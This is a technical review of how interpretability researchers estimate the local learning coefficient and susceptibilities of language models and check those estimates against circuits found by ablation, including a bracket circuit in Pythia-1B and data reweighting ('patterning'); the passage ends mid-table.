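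These figures treat C as roughly constant, at a few hundred samples or fewer. That range comes from the experiments the researchers ran, and a larger model might need many more samples before its averages become reliable. The compute needed for a reliable estimate could therefore grow faster than the formula implies.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

The weights of a real network are only approximately at a minimum of the population loss, as Elliott and Murfet acknowledge. The weights may not be near a minimum of the loss on a subset of the data.

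To estimate the size of this error, suppose the loss on the chosen data has slope s along some weight and no curvature. The pull keeps the chain around a displacement of −nβ·s/γ, where the average loss is lower than at the trained weights. The weight then contributes −(nβ)²·s²/γ to the LLC estimate, which is −3s² for the settings above. A slope of 0.5 contributes −0.75, which cancels the contribution of one and a half fully constrained weights. The error grows with the square of nβ, so raising nβ to get closer to the theoretical limit makes it worse.

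Susceptibilities are less vulnerable to this problem than data-restricted coefficients because their chains follow the loss on the training distribution and only record the loss on the probe data, so they don't drift toward weights that suit the probe data better. As a further precaution, *Structural Inference* used probe distributions with only one tenth new text, but this just divides the susceptibility by ten. The quality of the estimate depends on how close the weights are to a minimum on the training distribution.

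### From a finite sample to the population

The definitions use the population loss, but the chain uses the loss on a finite sample of text. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) compare a covariance that uses the population loss throughout with one that uses the loss on n independently drawn examples. They prove that the difference converges to zero in probability as β goes to zero and nβ goes to infinity. Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n satisfies both conditions.

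The theorem applies to singular models, where different weights can give the same predictions, and to observables restricted to one component. It has several conditions:

- The weights lie in a bounded region, and the loss is a smooth function of them that a power series can represent locally.
- The losses on individual examples, and the relative change in the data distribution, have finite fourth moments, which rules out very heavy tails.
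- The observable has "relatively finite variance": the mean of its square over the examples is at most a constant times the size of its mean.

The last condition can fail for the excess loss if the region contains two solutions that have the same average loss but make different predictions, so that their losses differ on individual examples. With somewhat stronger conditions on the moments, Elliott and Murfet also prove that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average error goes to zero.

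For the excess loss, both covariances converge to zero, so the convergence of their difference to zero is only weak evidence that they agree closely. In the earlier example with weights a and b, the susceptibility is −1/(4·(nβ)²), so even an estimator that always returned zero would have an error that converges to zero. The lemmas in the proof establish a stronger result, that the leading terms of the empirical and population averages agree up to a relative error of order √β. With a million texts and β = 1/log n, √β is about 0.27, which is not very small. With nβ fixed at 30, as in *Structural Inference*, it is about 0.005. The finite sample is therefore probably a minor source of error in these experiments, although an nβ of 30 is far from the limit that the theorem describes.

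The covariance formula behind Bayesian influence functions can also be justified without taking a limit. Elliott and Murfet point out in their primer that it is exact for any model and any finite sample. Someone who only wants to know how the posterior for a particular dataset depends on its examples doesn't need to consider the population.

The theorem does not cover the scale factor that researchers leave out of a component's susceptibilities. If the true values for three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 and omitting the factor multiplies them by 10, the estimates are 10, 20 and 30. Standardizing either set, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives the same result. Standardizing each head's susceptibilities therefore removes the factor exactly, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly the heads respond overall.

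All these results assume exact samples from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet describe SGLD as a further approximation that the theorem does not cover, and they cite an analysis showing that a chain with a constant step size stays biased however long it runs. The theorem therefore supports the formula, but it does not show that the estimates from a particular chain are accurate.

### What an estimate measures at a finite temperature

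Even a perfect sampler would not return the exact LLC, which describes the limit of infinite nβ. Ji and colleagues use a formula for what it would return instead when the loss is quadratic. Write t for nβ and r for 1/√γ, the spread that the pull allows a flat weight. If the loss has curvature m in some direction, it is ½m·u² at a displacement u. The local posterior is then Gaussian with variance 1/(t·m + 1/r²). Multiplying this by ½m gives the average loss, and multiplying by t gives the direction's contribution to the estimate. Summing over directions yields

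estimate = ½ · Σ t·r²·m / (1 + t·r²·m)

When t·r²·m is much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the direction contributes about ½·t·r²·m, which is proportional to its curvature. When t·r²·m is much larger than 1, the direction contributes nearly one half, however large its curvature. The transition between these cases is at a curvature of 1/(t·r²), where the direction contributes one quarter.

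Take r = 0.1 and three directions with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.1.

| Curvature | Contribution at t = 1 | Contribution at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04545 | 0.49995 |
| 1 | 0.00495 | 0.49950 |
| 0.1 | 0.00050 | 0.49505 |
| Sum | 0.05090 | 1.49450 |

The exact LLC is 3/2. At t = 100,000 the estimate is close to this value because all three directions count as constrained. At t = 1 the estimate instead reflects the total curvature, 89% of which comes from the steepest direction. Doubling that direction's curvature would raise the estimate by 74% at t = 1 but by less than 0.01% at t = 100,000. At t = 100 the three directions contribute 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, so the estimate depends on both the number of constrained directions and their curvatures.

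With the settings in *Structural Inference*, t·r² is 30/300, or 0.1, and the changeover is at a curvature of 10. How much a direction flatter than that contributes depends mostly on how steep it is, which is why the estimates in an earlier example ranked two components in the wrong order.

Raising t until the estimate stops changing gives the LLC if there is a clear gap between the constrained directions and the unused ones. Ji and colleagues looked for such a gap in Pythia-1B. For every component at 154 points in training, they computed the curvatures from the Fisher information, a matrix that expresses how steeply the model's predictions change in each weight direction. They measured each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same weight matrix. At the end of training, the estimate for a typical component was still close to a pure sum of curvatures when t·r² was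 10. It had fallen to 58% of that sum at a t·r² of 1,000, and to 4% at a million.

The estimate still never leveled off. As t·r² rose from 10,000 to a million, the estimate grew by a factor of about four for every tenfold increase, and beyond that it grew even faster as huge numbers of very flat directions began to count. No temperature is therefore a natural choice for counting the constrained directions in these components. An estimate has a definite meaning only when its t and r are given, and two estimates made with different settings may measure quite different things.

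The formula leaves out directions in which the loss rises as a fourth power, or in some other way that curvature doesn't capture. Singular learning theory differs most from classical statistics in these directions. In Pythia-1B they hardly affect the estimate as long as the weights stay close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions. With random displacements of a tenth of the weights' typical size, the average loss differs from the quadratic approximation by about 0.7%, and at four tenths by about 10%. In the panel of 33 components that Ji and colleagues examined most closely, the correction to the estimate at a t·r² of 10,000 was typically 0.03%. The exact LLC could still depend on such directions, but an estimate at these scales depends almost entirely on the curvatures.

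### Chains that change the model

These measurements concern small displacements, and SGLD chains may move much farther. Ji and colleagues checked how far the chains go in Pythia-1B, where they had already identified a circuit for closing brackets. They ran SGLD on five components and on the full model at four points in training, for a total of 24 cases with two chains each. They used settings from the standard software for these estimates (γ = 100, nβ = 636, 160 steps, and a step size of 0.00001 or 0.0001), then repeated all the runs with nβ = 1,700.

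The result was judged against a region in which the model's predictions count as preserved. In this region, the predictions differ from those of the trained model by at most 0.02 nats on average, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, the accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region with either nβ. The typical displacement was about 3 times the weights' typical size with the smaller steps and 7 times with the larger ones. The predictions typically changed by 1.6 to 3.5 nats, around a hundred times the 0.02-nat limit.

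The displacement comes mostly from the noise in the updates. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise accumulated over 160 steps has a standard deviation of about √0.0016, or 0.04, per weight, which is larger than the weights themselves. The gradient had little effect on the distance, since its contribution to each step was less than half a percent of the noise. Longer chains would have moved further, because at a γ of 100 the pull toward the starting weights still lets each weight that barely affects the loss spread by 0.1.

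Most of the resulting LLC estimates were negative, including at least 21 of the 24 at each nβ with the smaller step size. With the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLP layers diverged. The negative values occurred because the trained weights were not at a minimum of the loss for the chosen data. That loss counted only positions where a closing bracket comes next, but an opening bracket is usually also allowed there, and the trained model often gives it a higher probability. The chains in effect fine-tuned the model by finding weights that predict closing brackets more readily. With the smaller step size and an nβ of 636, the full model's chain lowered the loss on these positions from 1.38 nats at the end of training to 0.81.

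A stronger pull keeps the chains in place, but Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights within about a twentieth of their typical size takes a γ of roughly 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on where the chain goes, and the samples are just Gaussian noise around the trained weights. With an nβ of 636, t·r² is about 0.0009, so by the formula a direction counts as constrained only if its curvature is well above 1,100. The estimate then measures total steepness, which is still informative.

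Raising t as well would in principle restore the count, but it would require a much longer chain. The steepest direction, with curvature m, limits the step size ε to less than 4/(t·m + γ), because larger steps make the chain unstable. Along a flat direction, the chain needs about 2/(εγ) steps before its position no longer depends much on where it started. Together, these constraints mean that the chain needs at least (1 + t·r²·m)/2 steps to explore the flat directions even once. If t·r²·m is a million, that is half a million steps, compared with the few hundred that researchers usually run.

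The finding does not invalidate every estimate in a large model. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, which takes the same step size for every weight, while some other researchers adapt the step to each weight. Ji and colleagues also chose a narrow kind of data, which explains the negative values. The displacement is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the noise and the pull and would be about the same for any text. In smaller models, how much the displacement matters depends on the size of the weights. The settings for the three-million-weight transformer let a flat weight spread by 0.058, which is a small change only if the weights are typically much larger.

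Estimates from chains that wander far can still rank a model's components consistently. Ji and colleagues also ran a much larger set of SGLD estimates, over all components and checkpoints, with an even weaker pull toward the starting weights. In the full model at the end of training, the average loss rose to 10.6 nats, about what the model would get by giving every token the same probability. The values depended heavily on how they averaged the chain: using only the last 60 draws instead of all the updates typically made the estimates 1.9 times as large. Yet the order of the components hardly changed, with a typical rank correlation of 0.994 between the two methods. This order reflects how components respond to large disturbances, however, which the theory of the LLC does not cover.

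### Checks against known answers

The most direct way to test a sampler is to run it on a model whose true coefficient is known. Deep linear networks have been used for this, and Lau and colleagues found close agreement between the estimated and true coefficients in networks with up to 100 million weights. Their result shows that SGLD can be accurate even when a model has many weights. It is less reassuring about Pythia-1B, where the estimate keeps growing with t and never settles at a value that could be compared with a theoretical one.

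General convergence guarantees for SGLD are of little help here because, as Elliott and Murfet note, the standard proofs over the whole weight space rely on assumptions that singular models probably violate. They cite Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), who argue for judging samplers by how well they reproduce the posterior locally and provide benchmarks for doing so. A good score on these benchmarks is evidence about a sampler on the models tested, but it doesn't establish that the same settings suit another network.

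Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with samplers that check each proposed move. One of these shrinks the current displacement to about 44% of its size, adds fresh Gaussian noise and computes the loss at the new weights. If the loss is lower, the chain accepts the move. If the loss is higher by K, the chain accepts the move with probability exp(−t·K) and otherwise stays where it is. With this rule, known as a Metropolis step, the chain converges to exactly the local posterior, so the step size introduces no bias. The rule requires computing the loss on the full dataset at every step, whereas SGLD needs only a batch.

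They ran four chains for each of the 144 components on two kinds of bracket data, with r set to a tenth of the weights' typical size and t set to 1,000. All 288 cases passed the standard tests of whether the chains agree and contain enough independent draws. When they doubled or halved t or r for 18 of the components, the ranking barely changed (rank correlations of at least 0.975). But t·r² is only 10 at these settings, and the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the sum of each component's curvatures did (rank correlation 0.997).

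Sampling was harder at higher values of t. With a related sampler that also uses gradients, Ji and colleagues tried seven components at six points in training, with three radii and five values of t up to a million. For each of the 630 combinations, they sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. Both sets of samples passed the tests in only 405 combinations. The failures were concentrated in two places. One was at t of 100,000 or more, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take small steps and it moves slowly along the flat ones. The other was at the largest radius for the MLP layers, where the samples left the region in which predictions are preserved.

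For large t, they therefore relied on the formula and the measured curvatures, which require no chain. They tested the numerical method on a two-layer transformer small enough for them to compute all the curvatures exactly, and it reproduced the exact sums to nearly machine precision. In Pythia-1B, they compared it with independent draws from the Gaussian posterior of the quadratic loss, and at a t·r² of 10,000 the two agreed to within 10% in 99% of cases. These checks are good evidence that the computed values are right for the chosen t and r, but they don't identify the t and r at which the value would equal the exact LLC, which nobody has derived for a transformer trained on text.

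## Tests against mechanisms identified by other means

An accurate estimate can still have little to do with what a component does. To check for a connection, researchers need to compare the estimate with a mechanism they established without it. They have done this for simple automata, a circuit in Pythia-1B, the attention heads of a small transformer, and networks that learn from simulated physical systems.

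### Machines with a known program

The clearest case is a machine whose program we can read, such as the finite automata that Snikkers and colleagues studied. For automata that keep accepted and rejected strings apart, they prove that certain blocks of the response matrix have rank at most two, so every row in such a block is a linear combination of two fixed rows.

A program can limit the rank by limiting how the inputs affect the response. Suppose a string affects the response only through two quantities, x and y. Its row is then x times one fixed row plus y times another. For 100 strings and 10 rules, the block has 1,000 entries, but 220 numbers, two for each string and two for each rule, determine all of them.

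In their experiment, the rank did give information about the program. But the theorem predicts the rank from the program, and a low rank can have other causes. For example, the response matrix of the small transformer is close to rank one, and a term in the estimator that all the heads share may account for much of that. We also can't derive the rank that a language model's matrix should have, because nobody knows the model's program.

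### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues therefore reconstructed part of a language model's program by intervening on the model. They chose strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), because a simple algorithm solves the task. The algorithm keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top one and removes it.

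Pythia-1B has only partly learned this. With four types of bracket, its most probable token is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a bracket closes. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it gives the correct one the highest probability 86% of the time.

To find the components responsible, they set the output of each of the 144 heads and MLP layers to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They also restored components to an ablated model one at a time until it regained 80% of the original preference. They then used attention patterns, path patching and other standard methods to propose roles for 26 components.

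| Step of the algorithm | Components (layers counted from zero) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of the top bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

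To test the second step, they fitted 24 directions in the model's internal vectors that seemed to record the contents of the stack, then erased these directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. On new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the stack.

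The account is still incomplete. When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions they had named (for tokens, the stack, positions and answers) in the outputs of 24 components, the model retained about 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. Some components also reduce accuracy, since erasing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLPs raised it by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. But the evidence for the circuit comes only from interventions, so the circuit can serve as an independent reference for the geometry.

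### Ranking the components of the trained model

Ji and colleagues compared two rankings of the 144 components at the end of training. One used the component-restricted LLC estimates on bracket strings. The other used each component's ablation effect, measured as how far the model's predictions moved when they set the component's output to zero.

The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. If the underlying values have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, 0.64 means that two randomly chosen components are in the same order in both rankings about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

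An MLP layer in this model has 16 times as many weights as a head, so a general difference between the two types could produce a correlation by itself. However, the rankings also agreed within each type, with a correlation of 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs. At the temperature used, the estimates rank the components almost exactly as total curvature does. The agreement is therefore between ablation and curvature, and using total curvature instead of the estimates would probably give about the same correlations.

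When they repeated both measurements on 177 closing brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, which corresponds to the two rankings putting a pair in the same order about 55% of the time. Among the heads alone, the correlation was −0.18. It is hard to generalize from so few brackets, but the small sample can't by itself explain the disagreement, since both rankings describe the same 177 predictions.

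The size of the intervention doesn't explain the disagreement either. When Ji and colleagues reduced each output by only 1%, the correlation on natural text was still just 0.19. An ablation moves the weights' effect in one direction, toward a smaller output, while the LLC estimate averages over every direction in which the weights can move, and the two evidently give different rankings on natural text.

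The circuit seems to play some part in predicting brackets in ordinary text, since erasing the stack directions lowered accuracy on the natural brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%. But Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and in ordinary text the model can probably also use wording and grammar to predict which bracket comes next.

The result also depends on how one measures changes in the weights. For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues measured each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they instead let every weight vary by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The finite-temperature estimate of the LLC depends on the choice of coordinates, although the exact LLC doesn't, and the theory doesn't determine which coordinates are right. One can't choose them by how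 well they agree with ablation, because the test is meant to measure that agreement.

### Following the components through training

A component might rank high on both measures just because it is large or close to the output. A harder test is whether the two measures change at the same times during training. Ji and colleagues used six of their 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 for the statistics.

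For each component, they computed how much the Fisher trace and the ablation effect changed from one checkpoint to the next. The Fisher trace is the sum of the curvatures in all the component's weight directions. They removed from both series of changes whatever they could predict from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, then computed the rank correlation between what remained.

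The correlation had a median of 0.51 over the 144 components and was positive for 97% of them, so when a component's curvature rose unusually fast, its ablation effect usually did too. A second batch of bracket strings gave nearly the same result for the 33 components remeasured on it. The levels agreed less well than the changes, with a correlation of 0.59 that dropped to 0.15 after the same adjustments.

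The agreement between a component's curvature and its ablation effect could still reflect a pattern that the whole model shares. If all the components became more important in one period and less important in another, any component's curvature would correlate with any other's ablation effect. Ji and colleagues tested this by correlating each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all the components. The correlation was 0.50, almost the same as with the component's own effect. With the effect of a random other component, it was 0.26. For 82% of the components, the correlation with their own effect was higher than the typical correlation with another component's effect, so some of the agreement is specific to the component. But a change in the Fisher trace is much better evidence that the model as a whole is changing than that one component is acquiring a role.

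Much of a component's curvature comes from elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, a component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in its Fisher trace. Earlier layers, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mainly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose because the components' inputs changed, although changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered them. Restricting the measurement to one component's weights therefore doesn't isolate what that component has learned.

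### Constrained directions and the size of an effect

The Fisher trace adds up curvatures, but the LLC is supposed to count constrained directions. To get closer to a count, Ji and colleagues used their formula for the estimate at a much lower temperature. They also measured how quickly the predictions change when one scales a component's output slightly up or down.

The table gives the median correlations between changes in each quantity and changes in ablation effects. For the count and the sensitivity to scaling, the part that the Fisher trace could predict was also removed.

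| Quantity | Own effect, all 144 components | Own effect, 26 in the circuit | Own effect, 118 others | Median effect across the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The count is more specific than the trace, since it tracks a component's own effect much better than it tracks the model-wide effect. It works for ordinary components but hardly at all for those in the circuit, where a connection would be most useful. The same contrast appears within heads and within MLPs.

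Ji and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the number of constraints from their strength. Suppose a component outputs s·θ, where θ is a weight with a trained value of 1 and s is set by the rest of the network. The excess loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². If s grows from 1 to 2, the curvature rises from 1 to 4 and the excess loss at θ = 0 rises from 0.5 to 2, but there is still only one constrained direction. On their account, a circuit component becomes more important in the same way, by having a larger effect along directions that the data already constrain.

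This explanation is plausible, but the 0.09 is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The figure is adjusted for the Fisher trace, so it shows only that the count adds little to what the trace already predicts for these components. The count could still rise with the trace as the circuit develops.

Sensitivity to scaling has by far the highest correlations with ablation. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for it, the Fisher trace was almost uncorrelated with ablation (0.07). They recommend sensitivity to scaling as a measure of a component's role that doesn't depend on what replaces the output. However, it is measured by multiplying the output by a number close to one, which is a small version of ablation, where the output is multiplied by zero. The agreement therefore confirms that small and large interventions have similar effects more than it confirms the geometry.

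Both kinds of measurement can also miss components that back each other up. For example, let f = a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If the loss is the squared error in f, each weight has an LLC of 0 when it varies alone, but the joint LLC is 1/2. A researcher examining one weight at a time would therefore conclude from either measure that neither matters.

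The eight heads of layer 0 behaved somewhat like this. At step 32,000, ablating all of them together reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, changes in the sum of their Fisher traces tracked changes in the sum of their single ablation effects (0.71), but not changes in the effect of ablating them together (0.03).

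### Whether anything beyond curvature matters

Singular learning theory is supposed to provide information that curvature does not, and Ji and colleagues designed their measurements to separate the two. For each component, they computed how far the average loss departs from a quadratic. This correction is tiny as long as the predictions are preserved, and it revealed little about a component's role. After they adjusted for the Fisher trace, its correlation with the ablation effect was −0.24 in levels and −0.07 in changes. They conclude that the correction reflects a trend shared across the model and mainly affects samplers that move the weights too far.

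Estimates from such samplers can still track learning. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes to read, from the model's internal vectors, the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. As the probes improved over training, the SGLD estimates for single components changed with them, with a median correlation of 0.46 after adjustment. For changes between neighboring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. The estimates and the feature share a gradual trend, but the estimates can't be used to tell when the feature formed.

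For the whole model, much of the trend may simply reflect the model's falling loss. The SGLD estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the loss on closing brackets. The chains in this experiment usually ended with a very high loss, wherever they started. Since the estimate subtracts the loss at the trained weights, it rises as the model improves, even if nothing else changes. This explanation fits less well after step 2,000, and the loss alone does not explain the trends for single components. Still, an estimate could appear to track the growth of complexity when it mostly tracks performance.

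Ji and colleagues did find a connection for pairs of components that remained after they adjusted for curvature. They measured how changing the output of one component alters the network's response to another, and compared this with how far the effect of ablating both differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The median correlations for 43 pairs in the circuit were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The result is consistent but small, and 28 of the 43 circuit pairs consist of two heads from layer 0.

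The correspondence that Ji and colleagues report between singular learning theory and circuits is real, but for single components nearly all of it involves the Fisher information, which researchers have long used to measure the importance of weights. The count of constrained directions is also a function of the same curvatures, equal to half the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay defined for Bayesian neural networks in 1992. The experiment therefore supports measuring components geometrically, but doesn't show that these measurements require singular learning theory. It covers one model and one artificial task, so other tasks could depend more on what curvature leaves out.

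### Susceptibilities and ablation

*Structural Inference* makes the most direct comparison between susceptibilities and ablation, using a transformer with three million weights. For each of two heads, 0:0 and 1:2, it compares the head's per-token susceptibility with the change in the token's loss from setting the head's output to zero. The correlation was close to zero for both heads, on both computer code and mathematics problems.

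The paper lists this result among its sanity checks, as evidence that susceptibilities detect something that ablation misses. In a legal text, for instance, induction patterns stand out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the effects of ablating it. This can happen when later layers compensate for an ablated head.

The other reading is that ablation has failed to confirm that susceptibilities measure what they are supposed to. According to the paper, a negative susceptibility means that a head helps to predict a token. If so, removing the head should usually raise the loss on that token, and there should be at least a modest negative correlation. The correlation would also be near zero if the susceptibilities were mostly noise. The researchers also found no simple relation in a preliminary comparison with neurons that directly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens.

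The test is less damaging than this suggests, because it used the raw susceptibilities. The first principal component, which is nearly the same for every head, accounts for about 95% of their variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. Even if ablation matched the remaining, head-specific part perfectly and was unrelated to the shared part, the size of the correlation for a typical head would be only about √0.05 ≈ 0.22 in layer 0 and √0.01 = 0.1 in layer 1. With some sampling noise, even a strong relationship could easily go undetected.

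So the near-zero correlation doesn't establish either reading. A better test would first remove the shared response and include the induction heads, whose function researchers know best. For now, the main evidence that susceptibilities agree with ablation comes from whole heads, where the second principal component separates the induction circuit from the other heads in four training runs.

### Networks trained on physical data

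Hitchcock and colleagues tested susceptibilities on networks trained on data from simulated physical systems, using a check other than ablation. They know which features of the data matter and can check a prediction by retraining.

Their main experiment used the transformer that learns to generate grids with a connected path from bottom to top. The transformer has 15 million weights, and its 16 × 16 training grids came from distributions with density parameters between 0.35 and 0.6. The observable was the loss at one density, and the shift in the data was a small increase in that density.

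This susceptibility was negative at densities below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. It shrank toward zero as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model gradually adapting to the whole mixture of densities. The pattern would probably appear for many kinds of data and has no particular connection with paths.

To isolate the paths, they used the fact that the model fills in the grid one cell at a time, starting from the bottom row. They call a cell critical if, given the cells filled in so far, it must be occupied for any path to reach the top. The loss is a sum over cells, so the susceptibility is too, and they could compute the part that comes from critical cells. This part was positive at every density and largest at the lowest ones. They took this to mean that the model can improve more easily by learning about paths when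 the density is low.

If they were right, the model should learn about paths sooner from a training set with more low-density grids. They retrained it on mixtures that favored low or high densities and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster in the grids it generated. Models learned to produce tall clusters faster when trained on more low-density grids and more slowly when trained on more high-density grids.

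This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data and measured the outcome without using susceptibilities. But it concerns only the direction of one effect, which there may be easier ways to predict. A path probably has fewer alternatives at low density, so one might expect more critical cells and more opportunities to learn about them. Hitchcock and colleagues compared the susceptibility with the loss, the size of the loss gradient and the alignment between two gradients. None of these three predicted the result as cleanly as the susceptibility did, although the alignment had a somewhat similar pattern.

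Their experiment with particles in a box tests the connection to a component. They gave each possible state x a weight proportional to exp(h·ψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all the collisions. With h = 0 the data are unchanged, and a small positive h favors states with strong collisions. The susceptibility is then

χ = −Cov_w[φ(w), Cov_x(ψ(x), ℓ(x, w))]

where ℓ(x, w) is the loss on state x. The inner covariance runs over states and is large for weights that do especially badly on collisions. The outer one runs over the local posterior.

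The transformer processes each particle separately and uses attention heads to pass information between them, so the heads must be involved in predicting collisions. This gives an independent reason to expect the susceptibility to change sign only when the heads alone could vary, as it did. However, the only evidence linking the sign change to learning about collisions is that they happened at the same time, and this doesn't show how the heads handle collisions.

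### Whether the responses are reproducible

A measurement should give similar results when repeated. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, objects that work on susceptibilities does not address whether susceptibilities meet this standard. A susceptibility is an average over a posterior, so there is no second run to compare with the first.

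Truong made such a comparison using a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 97. Truong continued training three times from each of 114 checkpoints, using different random batches each time. Each repeat had two branches, identical except that one used three times the usual weight decay (a pull of the weights toward zero) for 200 steps. The response was the difference between the branches' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, after 500 steps. The reproducibility score was 0.934, where a value near 1 means that responses vary much less between repeats from one checkpoint than between checkpoints. The score was lower over longer periods.

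The objection is correct about the definition, but it applies differently to the exact susceptibility and its estimate. The exact value is fixed for a given network and dataset, whereas the estimate can vary between runs because it comes from chains with random noise. One could run new chains from the same checkpoint and compare the differences between repeats with the differences between heads or tokens. Ji and colleagues did something close to this for LLC estimates when they required four separate chains to agree. For susceptibilities, the agreement between separately trained models suggests that the largest patterns are reproducible, but it is much weaker evidence about the value for a single token.

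Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how their results depend on the sampler's settings. They argue that the successful prediction about training data and the match with the error on collisions support the measurements anyway. This argument is reasonable for the large, simple patterns they report, but it wouldn't be enough to support finer distinctions, such as the order of two similar heads.

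Truong also found that checkpoints with similar measurements did not reliably respond in similar ways, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing them by distance. Fifteen measurements of the weights, internal activity and gradients helped to predict how a checkpoint would respond relative to others in the same run, even after allowing for the loss and the size of the weights. Truong then used these measurements to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. The matches seemed to be 16.1% better than those based on loss and weight size alone. But when Truong shuffled between runs the part of the measurements that loss and weight size could not predict, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

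None of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility, so the result doesn't show that response matrices have the same problem. But the clusters in Pythia-14M also depend on distances, here between the responses to different tokens. A similar control would shuffle the part of each token's response that its spelling, neighbors and loss can't predict. If the clusters remained after the shuffling, they would depend little on how the model processes the tokens.

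## Changing a model by reweighting its training data

If a pattern in the data is responsible for a structure inside a network, a new network trained on more or less of that pattern should develop more or less of the structure. The response matrix can't establish this by itself, because it describes a network that has already been trained. Wang and Murfet therefore developed a method called patterning, which uses the matrix in reverse. They choose a change to make inside the model, compute which change in the training data should produce it, and retrain.

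### From a desired change to training weights

For this purpose it is convenient to turn the response matrix on its side, so that it has a row for each observable and a column for each training example. Call it X. Give example j the weight 1 + α·sⱼ in the training loss, where α sets the overall strength and the sⱼ add up to zero, so that the total weight stays the same. By the covariance formula, the posterior averages of the observables then change, to first order, by

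change = αβ · X · s

Patterning starts from the desired change d and solves for s with the pseudo-inverse of X, giving s = X⁺·d. X usually has far more columns than rows, so many choices of s produce the same change. X⁺ selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, which disturbs the data least. The predicted change is then αβ·d. If no s produces d exactly, X⁺ gives one that comes as close as possible.

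Consider two heads, A and B, and two examples from a large training set. The other examples absorb the compensating change in weight, which is tiny for each of them. (If the two examples were the whole training set, each head's susceptibilities would average to zero over them, and no reweighting could move the heads independently.) Set α and β to 1, and let X be

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
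| Head A | 3 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 3 |

To raise A's observable by 1 and leave B's unchanged, we need 3s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₁ + 3s₂ = 0. The solution is s₁ = 0.375 and s₂ = −0.125, so the examples get weights of 1.375 and 0.875.

The pseudo-inverse reaches the same answer through the singular value decomposition. Adding one unit of weight to each example raises both heads by 4. Adding one unit to example 1 and removing one from example 2 raises A by 2 and lowers B by 2. The factors 4 and 2 are the singular values of X. The target (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Dividing each part by its singular value gives (0.125, 0.125) and (0.25, −0.25), which add up to (0.375, −0.125). If a singular value is zero, no reweighting can produce that part of the target, and the pseudo-inverse leaves it out.

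### Small singular values

Suppose the two heads respond almost identically, so that the entries of X are 2.01 on the diagonal and 1.99 off it. The singular values are then 4 and 0.02. Raising A alone requires s₁ ≈ 25.1 and s₂ ≈ −24.9, so example 2 gets a weight of about −24, which would train the model to predict that example badly.

The solution is also very sensitive to errors. If sampling noise shifts each entry by 0.015, less than 1%, the estimated matrix could have 1.995 on the diagonal and 2.005 off it, and the computed weights would push the heads in the wrong direction. Elliott and Murfet give the rule that an error of δ in a singular value σ produces an error of about δ/σ² in the pseudo-inverse. An error of 0.002 in σ therefore changes the pseudo-inverse by about 0.0005 when σ is 2, but by about 5 when σ is 0.02.

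They recommend ridge regularization, which replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ) for a chosen λ. With λ = 0.01, the factor for the singular value 4 remains about 0.25, while the factor for 0.02 falls from 50 to 1.9. The last column of the table shows how each solution would change the heads if the true matrix were the one with 2.01 and 1.99.

| Matrix used | Method | s₁, s₂ | Actual change in A, B |
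|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Pseudo-inverse | 25.1, −24.9 | 1.00, 0.00 |
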